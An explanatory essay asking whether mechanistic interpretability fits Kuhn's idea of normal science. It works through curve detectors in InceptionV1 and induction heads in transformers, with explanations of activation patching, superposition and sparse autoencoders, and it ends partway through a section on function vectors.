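# Is mechanistic interpretability the part of AI alignment closest to normal science?

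## What normal science means, and what interpretability researchers study

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and computations responsible. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and the field tries to close that gap, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Much of the work is motivated by AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers think interpretability is closer than any other alignment agenda to what the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, because its practitioners share tools and a vocabulary and build on one another's results. Others reply that the field is in crisis, that it never had good foundations, or that it studies what is easy rather than what matters.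 Kuhn's term has a more precise and less flattering meaning than its everyday use suggests.

### Kuhn's account of how a science develops

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, began with subjects that do not yet have a paradigm. He first used that word for a widely recognised achievement that for a time gives a community model problems and solutions. His best-known case is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another gave attraction and repulsion equal standing, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Each group could explain some effects but had trouble explaining others. Because writers could not assume common ground, they kept rebuilding the subject from its foundations.

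The fluid theorists then had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the next generation. He never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but his theory still became a paradigm, because a paradigm only has to be better than its rivals.

From then on, electricians could take the foundations for granted and study selected effects with special equipment. Kuhn called such work normal science. Normal scientists measure the facts that are revealing according to the paradigm, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and clear up ambiguities in the theory. They are not looking for surprises. Kuhn compared their problems to jigsaws and crosswords because the solver can assume a solution exists, and because rules limit what counts as one. For example, a child who scatters jigsaw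 pieces into a pretty picture has not solved the jigsaw.

Kuhn wrote that pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. He added that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that cannot be stated with its concepts and instruments, and that one reason normal science seems to move so fast is that scientists concentrate on solvable problems. So interpretability could match Kuhn's description very well and still contribute little to alignment.

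An anomaly is a result that the paradigm cannot account for, and most anomalies do little harm. Eighteenth-century physicists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed altering the inverse-square law at small distances. Most kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, an anomaly threatens the paradigm when it undermines everyday practice, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that much of the field relies on. Kuhn calls a widespread loss of confidence in the paradigm a crisis, and the symptoms he lists include competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and to debate over fundamentals. A crisis may end in a revolution, in which the community adopts a new paradigm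 incompatible with the old one. The new paradigm solves the worst anomalies and keeps most of the old successes, though not necessarily all.

Researchers therefore debate fundamentals both before a field has matured and after its paradigm has begun to fail. We can't tell which condition interpretability is in just from hearing its researchers argue about basic definitions. We also need to know whether they ever shared puzzles and accepted solutions.

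Readers complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" too loosely (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses), and in a 1969 postscript he separated two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a community share, including beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem from which newcomers learn how the field works and which later work imitates. Kuhn thought the narrow sense was the deeper one. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises, because they cannot yet see a new problem as like one already solved. Newton's f = ma becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling body and mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a pendulum, and students learn to make that step by working examples, since the formula alone does not show them how.

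In the postscript, Kuhn also dropped his view that immature fields lack paradigms, because every competing school has one. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. He had in mind small groups, typically of perhaps a hundred specialists, so a young field is not too small for his terms. He also allowed a good deal of disagreement within a group. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used the laws of combining proportions while arguing, sometimes vehemently, over whether atoms existed.

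### Five questions to put to a case

Kuhn left no checklist, but his account suggests five questions that one can ask of any line of research.

1. Is there a shared vocabulary? The members of a mature community use an expression such as f = ma without dispute, and they also agree on how to pick out the forces and masses in a given situation. A common word is not enough if people attach it to different things.
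2. Are there shared tools? Experimenters who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb found one because existing theory told him to measure the force between point charges and he built an apparatus for it. A tool in Kuhn's sense comes with an agreed account of what it measures.
3. Is there an exemplar that others repeat and extend? Kuhn likened a scientific paradigm to a judicial decision in the common law, which later courts apply under new or stricter conditions. Plain copying would not be enough.
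4. Do later results correct and add to earlier ones? Between 1741 and 1901 physicists made some two dozen measurements of the gravitational constant, returning again and again to the same quantity in the hope of a better value.
5. Is there an agreed standard for a good explanation? Someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must show, from optical theory, that its numbers really are wavelengths. Otherwise colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing. Agreement on a standard can still leave room for judgement: Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory insupportable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to remove it.

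The answers need not line up. A group may share its software completely and disagree about what the software reveals.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a very large arithmetical function built out of simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. A neuron takes the numbers coming from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, the output of neuron j is

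a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j),

where the a_i are the outputs of the earlier neurons, the w_ij are the weights and b_j is the constant. Researchers call the output a_j the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's errors. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But billions of exact numbers are not an explanation of how the network works.

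### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), a team then at OpenAI, proposed units for such an explanation in the essay *Zoom In*. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they called speculative. They modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, and Olah and colleagues cited it to show that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it may prove false.

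The essay's first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector of n numbers, and a direction is a weighted combination of those neurons, the simplest case being a single neuron. The essay's glossary is broader: it defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, and a "meaningful" feature as one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. These definitions are not equivalent. Every direction in a layer is a scalar function of the input, but whether it is meaningful depends partly on what people can put into words. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey later listed the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" among the field's unsolved anomalies.

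The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. If two features in adjacent layers are the directions n₁ and n₂, written as row vectors, and W is the matrix of weights between the layers, the strength of the edge is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. When each feature is a single neuron, this is one entry of W.

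InceptionV1 has a circuit that detects dog heads. Across three layers, it has separate, mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. Olah and colleagues had thought the network might use a cruder solution, a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They regarded claims about circuits as falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They accepted that such claims cover much less than the whole network's behaviour.

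The third claim is universality, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The team called its own evidence for this anecdotal. It had found a couple of low-level visual features in several image networks. If universality failed, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year. The fourth of the five questions, whether findings accumulate from one model to the next, depends heavily on universality.

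Researchers could already see an obstacle in 2020. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five connections that nobody can consider separately. The team traced a case in which one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

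They called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network use fewer neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, as long as features that overlap, such as cars and dogs, seldom occur together. If networks do this, studying neurons one at a time will not recover the features, and researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, a kind of second network, to separate them. Olah and colleagues also drew on Kuhn to describe interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", which Sharkey and others dispute.

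### How a transformer passes information along

Present-day language models are transformers, and their parts differ from those of an image classifier. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that each position in the text carries through all the layers. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector at a position is

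x_final = x_start + (sum of all attention-head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs).

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of what is stored there, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons like those described above. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

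Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can isolate what any single head wrote into it. The effect of that contribution is harder to work out, since later heads and MLP layers take it as input. Transformer researchers often treat whole heads as the nodes of a circuit, which are much coarser units than the features in *Zoom In*, so "circuit" now refers to diagrams at very different scales.

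### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means removing or neutralising it to see what changes. Sharkey points out that neuroscientists follow the same principle when they burn or cool a region of a brain. The simplest method sets the part's output to zero. But if the part never outputs zero in normal running, a drop in performance may only show that later layers received unusual input. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average output over many inputs.

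Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value from one run with the corresponding value from another to test what that value causes. For example, one run could use the prompt "The capital of France is" and the other "The capital of Poland is", with each run scored by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw". The figures in this example are invented.

1. Run the France prompt and store all the activations. The logit difference is 4.0.
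2. Run the Poland prompt. The difference is −3.0, so the model favours "Warsaw".
3. Run the Poland prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last position with the output stored from the France run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual. The difference is now 1.2.

The patching score is the share of the gap that the single replacement has closed:

(1.2 − (−3.0)) / (4.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.2 / 7.0 = 0.6.

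A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the whole difference. At 0.6, this head's output carries enough information about the country to change the answer from "Warsaw" to "Paris".

This doesn't show that the model needs the head. To test that, researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting the head's output from the Poland run into the France run. Suppose the difference then falls only from 4.0 to 3.3, a tenth of the gap. Other heads probably supply the same information, so losing one has little effect. A researcher who ran only this second test might leave the head out of the circuit, even though the first test alone would have led them to call it central.

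The choice of contrasting prompt matters just as much. Both prompts above ask for a capital, so patching between them can show where the model handles the country, but not where it handles the request for a capital. If a team replaced the Poland prompt with "The currency of France is" and compared "Paris" with "euro", the same head might score close to zero. Two teams can therefore patch the same head in the same model and report very different numbers without either making a mistake.

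## Curve detectors in an image classifier

*Zoom In* promised detailed studies of particular neurons. One of the most thorough is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examines ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds best at its own orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months trying to establish that these neurons detect curves.

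The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. Most accepted that the first layer learns edge detectors, while many doubted that any neuron detects ears or cars. Curves fell between these two cases. They are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels that the team could trace its connections back to the image. InceptionV1 was trained only to label photographs correctly, but its curve detectors were not very surprising. As *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article from the same project, points out, biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals.

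The team split "this neuron detects curves" into four claims:

- Curves cause the neuron to fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- The neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures.
- It has no important second function.
- The ten neurons together cover every orientation.

### What makes the neurons fire

In feature visualisation, researchers adjust an image's pixels step by step to maximise one neuron's activation. For the ten neurons this always produced curves, even when the team rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which is good evidence that curves cause the firing. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and most activations are far weaker.

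So the team also looked at photographs, mainly for a single neuron, 3b:379. It fires in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its feature visualisation. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly off in orientation. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is near zero for straight lines and most negative for curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

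Many of the most exciting photographs showed clocks, so 3b:379 could have been a clock detector. To check, the team worked out which earlier neurons were responsible. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that a neuron applies the same weights at every position of the image to a small window of the layer below. Before the ReLU, the neuron's total at position p is

z(p) = Σ_i Σ_Δ W_i(Δ) a_i(p + Δ) + b,

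where i runs over the neurons of the previous layer, 3a, and Δ over the positions in the window. Each product W_i(Δ) a_i(p + Δ) is what one earlier neuron contributed from one place. (The formula skips a ReLU inside the real connection, a simplification that Olah and colleagues acknowledged.) When the team turned these contributions back into pictures, they saw the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well, except that the neuron also fired at many images he had called unrelated. The contribution pictures showed faint curves in many of those. The team concluded that 3b:379 detected curves better than Cammarata, who had begun to see afterimages. They may be right, but I would trust the blind labels more, because the pictures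 show what the 3a neurons respond to, and some of those neurons are themselves curve detectors, so the pictures will tend to contain curves.

Strong activations are so rare that they hardly show up on a plot of how often each level occurs, and most of the stimuli that count as curves fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors, and for the same reason gave no precision-recall curve, a standard way of scoring a detector. Instead they multiplied each activation level by its frequency, so an activation of 400 that occurs once in 10,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 4 that occurs once in 100. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire, which is plausible, though 45% is a lot to explain that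 way.

Drawings allowed a cleaner test because the team could set each curve's orientation and radius exactly. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The colour of the drawing and whether it was filled in made little difference. The team also drew angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right slope. An angle activated a neuron somewhat when one of its arms lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and more when the whole angle resembled that curve. The response grew as the team rounded off the corner.

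The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so "a curve at this orientation" describes the neuron's general behaviour better than it predicts the response to a particular image.

To test how a neuron responds to orientation, the team rotated photographs that excited it. As the photographs turned, the neuron's activation fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The team borrowed this test from neuroscience.

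### Reading the weights and rewriting them

The weights provide a different kind of evidence from stimulating a neuron and observing its response. Layer 3a already contains cruder curve detectors, and each connects to a 3b detector through a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the 3b neuron adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. This probably helps explain why the 3a detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees and the 3b detectors do not respond to them.

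The pattern of weights rotates from one 3b curve detector to the next. In the following layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the detectors much as one would expect. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything other than curves makes the detectors fire, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

The boldest test was to rebuild the detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by hand, using what they had learned from studying the network. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, which progress from edges to rudimentary lines, then to lines and early curves, and finally to curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its rotational symmetry reduces how much needs explaining by a factor of about fifty.

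The handwritten neurons approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture. We also can't infer from a match on drawings how much of InceptionV1's performance the handwritten neurons would restore. Measuring that requires deleting the natural detectors, counting the extra mistakes on photographs, then inserting the handwritten ones and counting how many of those mistakes go away.

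### Why the case was persuasive, and what it left open

Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way. Feature visualisation can miss a second, weaker stimulus that the neuron also responds to. Photographs that contain curves may also contain clocks, so the neuron could be detecting either. Drawings only test shapes that someone thought to draw. Reading the weights doesn't depend on a choice of images, but a reader can see a pattern in a few large weights and overlook many small ones. Someone who thinks 3b:379 detects something else has to explain why it passes all these tests, and why a program written on the assumption that it detects curves behaves similarly.

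As Olah and colleagues acknowledged, the argument does not rule out rare secondary stimuli. It also does not explain why the detectors respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel, an effect the team called combing. None of several proposed explanations was clearly best.

The study took months, which worried some people, including the team, who had expected to understand the curve detector family in a week. They answered that the basics of a neuron family are usually visible at a glance and that they spent the months on detail. That is reassuring if a glance is reliable, but it took the long study to show that it was reliable here.

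The fourth claim, that the ten neurons cover every orientation, was also a little too strong. The team's plot of responses by orientation had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### The return to InceptionV1

Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) studied the same model again, this time with sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gorton trained them on a total of 5 billion activations from five early layers, then tested the resulting features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's team had used.

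Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that those neurons did not cover. The network had been representing those curves with combinations of neurons.

Gorton also used an autoencoder to split one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly into three features: a detector for each of the two orientations and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the size of the feature activations. The double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which is consistent with the suspicion but also shows that the decomposition depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton described the paper as a very early report and said its examples were probably typical, but did not defend this systematically.

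### Do other networks learn the same detectors?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the usual set of labelled photographs. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said they occur in every vision model his team had looked at. Animals have them too, so the case that different networks learn the same features seems strong for curves in particular.

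Universality is a much broader claim, and even the curve evidence does not meet the test that Olah and colleagues set for it. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature carefully in several models and then show that the same weights build it in each. Two neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. Cammarata's team planned a third article comparing curve detectors across models.

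Broader comparisons have given mixed results. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the others. The models shared a set of interpretable dimensions, but individual neurons had no standard counterpart in other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a study of language models, cites early work that had limited success in matching neurons directly, and attributes part of the difficulty to neurons with several meanings.

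These findings are compatible with curve detectors appearing everywhere. Two networks could both cover the full circle of orientations, one with ten neurons and the other with combinations of thirty, without any neuron in the first matching a neuron in the second. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find support for the weak version in recurring features and circuits. The strong version has less support, and much of it comes from similarity scores that recent studies found fragile. If only the weak version holds, a researcher who moves to a new model can expect to find curve detection but will have to locate it again.

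### Curve detectors and the five questions

The vocabulary works well for curves because the team defined its labels precisely enough for another researcher to apply them. An opposing curve, for instance, differs from the preferred one by more than 45 degrees. Neurons are harder to label one layer later. Photographs show that neuron 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, but without them it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd secondary responses. The team conceded that naming such a neuron is a judgement call. The meaning of "feature" has also changed, from single neurons in the 2020 study to dictionary entries in Gorton's.

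Gorton could reuse the earlier drawings and plots and compare new results directly with old ones. Gorton also checked Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation. Its version of InceptionV1 had small errors in one type of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour, and Gorton submitted a correction. Kuhn thought this sort of unglamorous calibration was typical of normal science.

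The curve detector work fits normal science best as an exemplar. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) called the work of Cammarata and colleagues a "promising template" for interpreting image networks. *Image Model Interpretability* lists as an open problem whether researchers can reverse-engineer circuits in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, as rigorously as *Curve Circuits* did. In the original project, researchers applied the same methods to neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, a feature they had not anticipated.

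Later work has corrected and extended the early curve studies. Gorton filled gaps in the 2020 catalogue and left most of it unchanged. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey places the curve studies in a first wave of interpretability that ended because the neuron-by-neuron approach failed on neurons with several meanings. The curve results outlasted that approach, as Kuhn would have expected of a good solution. But Gorton's is a short, early paper, and one follow-up in four years is little compared with two dozen measurements of the gravitational constant.

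Researchers agreed least on what makes an explanation good enough. Olah and colleagues thought their evidence met the standards of neuroscience, but also said that interpretability had no shared way to evaluate results. Nobody had fixed how much of a neuron's output a label must account for, so a reader can take the 55% for 3b:379 as a success or as a warning. The open-problems list also suggests testing the curve circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps out the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. According to the list, extending the test to images would take significant conceptual effort.

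## Induction heads in language models

By 2021 Chris Olah, first author on *Zoom In*, was at the AI company Anthropic, where a team was trying to reverse-engineer transformers as he and his colleagues had done with InceptionV1. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with about the simplest models available, transformers with at most two layers and only attention heads, no MLPs. In the two-layer models they found heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which they called induction heads. If "door" came after "green" once, and "green" comes up again, such a head makes "door" more likely as the next word. Within a few months the team made a much larger claim, that heads like these give language models most of their ability to learn from a prompt.

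### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains "green door", and the model has just read "green" a second time. To copy "door", a head has to attend to the position of "door", which is the right place because the word before it is "green". But a head computes its attention only from what the residual stream holds at the two positions it compares, so an earlier head must have already written information about "green" at the position of "door".

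1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends at every position to the position just before, and adds that token's identity to the stream. At B the stream now holds two facts: the token here is "door", and the token before it was "green".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "green", with the "token before" entry at each earlier position. The entry at B matches, so B gets most of the attention.
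3. The induction head copies the token at B, which raises the logit of "door".

The algebra is short. An attention head multiplies the stream at the current position i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream at each position j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Write e(t) for the starting vector of token t. After the previous-token head has run, the stream at j contains e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1}), where P is the matrix which that head applies to whatever it moves. The induction head's score therefore includes the term

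e(t_i)ᵀ W e(t_{j−1}), with W = W_Qᵀ W_K P.

If W gives large values when the two tokens are the same, the score is highest just after each earlier copy of A, where the preceding token matches the current one. Other matrices determine what information the head moves from the positions it attends to. In an induction head, they make the model more likely to predict the tokens it attends to.

An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position, so a one-layer model cannot form one. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, ten of the twelve heads copied more crudely, making tokens from earlier in the text more likely without checking what came before them.

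The behaviour does not always come from this circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported signs of another route in OpenAI's GPT-2. In this route, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This is weak universality, because the two circuits use roughly the same algorithm but encode the information differently.

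### How researchers recognise one

On ordinary text, a head might favour "door" because "door" often follows "green" in English. Researchers therefore test heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the only way to predict the next token is to notice the repetition. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as one that, on such sequences, attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

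Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, computed a simple score with TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research. They drew 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀, wrote them out twice, and for each head added up

S = Σ_{i=1}^{50} a(r′_i → r_{i+1}),

where r′_i is the i-th token of the second copy and a(r′_i → r_{i+1}) is the attention that the head gives, from there, to the token that followed r_i the first time. They averaged over 1,000 sequences and divided by the total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

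There is no natural cut-off for calling a head an induction head, and Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads. Their score measures only attention. Olsson and colleagues also wanted induction heads to copy, but one head they presented as an induction head in a large model scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on a copying scale from −1 to 1. So the label is clear for typical induction heads but a little loose for borderline ones.

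### How good the explanation is in small models

Elhage and colleagues first ran their two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads behaved as predicted. They then checked the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain mixtures of tokens), while a random matrix has about as many negative as positive. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both the matching matrix and the copying matrix were overwhelmingly positive. The team conceded that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. They also considered whether the check was circular, because they had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head. They argued that a strong connection could just as well have been negative.

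Adam Scherlis, an outside researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran a stricter test. He found induction heads in other two-layer models, replaced their attention with idealised versions, and measured how much of the damage from ablating a head the idealised version would undo. The idealised previous-token head recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10%. About a quarter of the head's effect therefore remained unexplained, even in a model with two layers and no MLPs. The induction head is still among the best-explained parts of any language model, so most other parts are understood less completely.

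### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model does better because of what is in the prompt, with no change to its weights. One way to measure it is few-shot learning, in which researchers put several solved examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with French translations, and see whether the model can do the next one. Olsson and colleagues used another measure, which does not depend on a choice of tasks. A model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so lower is better. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, and treated the drop as the amount the model had learned from the text in between.

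Literal copying could hardly account for all in-context learning. Olsson et al. hypothesized that large models also contain fuzzy induction heads, which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and predict something similar to what followed it, and that such heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It came from 34 transformers: small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, larger ones with up to 13 billion parameters, and some with an altered architecture.

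*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* first examines snapshots of each model saved during training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (the paper elsewhere gives 1 to 3 billion for the small models), and induction heads formed in the same window. The drop in loss between early and late in a text rose from under 0.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, to about 0.4, and stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. After the change, a model tested on the opening of *Harry Potter* was better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had come after "Mrs" both times before.

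That pattern of errors is persuasive, but something else might have caused both developments. Perhaps a model learns at that point to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads are one of several results. The team also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so "at the same time" is imprecise for those models.

The second argument was an intervention. The team trained models in which each head could blend the key at a position with the key from the position before:

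k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}.

Training sets α for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's job, so an induction head needs only one layer. With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the sudden change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The team presented smeared-key models only at these two sizes.

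Their best evidence came from ablation. They removed heads one at a time from the small models, holding later heads' attention patterns fixed, and found that nearly all the in-context learning of the attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, since a mechanism may depend on heads and MLPs together. The team had no ablations for the large models, because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model.

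For the large models, they looked at individual heads instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on invented lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number stands for a combination of categories (month and animal, colour and fruit). At each colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same type, even where the words were different. These examples are striking, but they cannot show how much such heads contribute to in-context learning.

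In the last two arguments, the team reasoned from what it already knew. The weights of a two-layer attention-only model show how induction heads work, and since a longer text contains more earlier cases to match, the heads should help more as the text goes on. The measurements also looked much the same in small and large models, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same too.

Olsson and colleagues rated each argument by model size. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads do *most* of the in-context learning:

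| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| Abstract behaviour | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | Not rated | Not rated |
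| Continuity across sizes | Not rated | Not rated | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also makes a weaker claim, that induction heads do *some* of the in-context learning in language models. It rates the evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small models, both with and without MLPs, and as medium in large models. Few papers in the field rate their own evidence so explicitly.

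"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also lists unexplained results. One is that the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model with more than one layer, from tiny ones to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models are better at using context, but they gain their whole advantage over smaller ones early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. A score that starts at token 50 misses it.

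### How the heads form

Later studies changed the view that induction heads emerge suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues had tracked the model's total in-context learning and the scores of its heads. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2024 study by Singh and others found that, in a controlled setting, many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour. The study also found that the heads' contributions largely add up, so the sharp transition comes from the total and a model's ability can jump even if no single part does.

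In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically why induction heads form. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length takes about four times as much training. This is puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, since nobody in the exchange doubts that induction heads exist or what they do. The quadratic law may not hold for a full-sized model trained on ordinary text.

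### Function vectors and few-shot learning

The claim about in-context learning ran into more trouble. In 2023 two groups independently extracted compact vectors for tasks from certain attention heads. When one of these function vectors is added to a model's activations, the model does the task without seeing any examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced the vectors to a small set of heads in the open model GPT-J. When the prompt contained worked examples, these heads attended to the answers, much as induction heads would. Some were induction heads, but others showed no induction pattern on random tokens.

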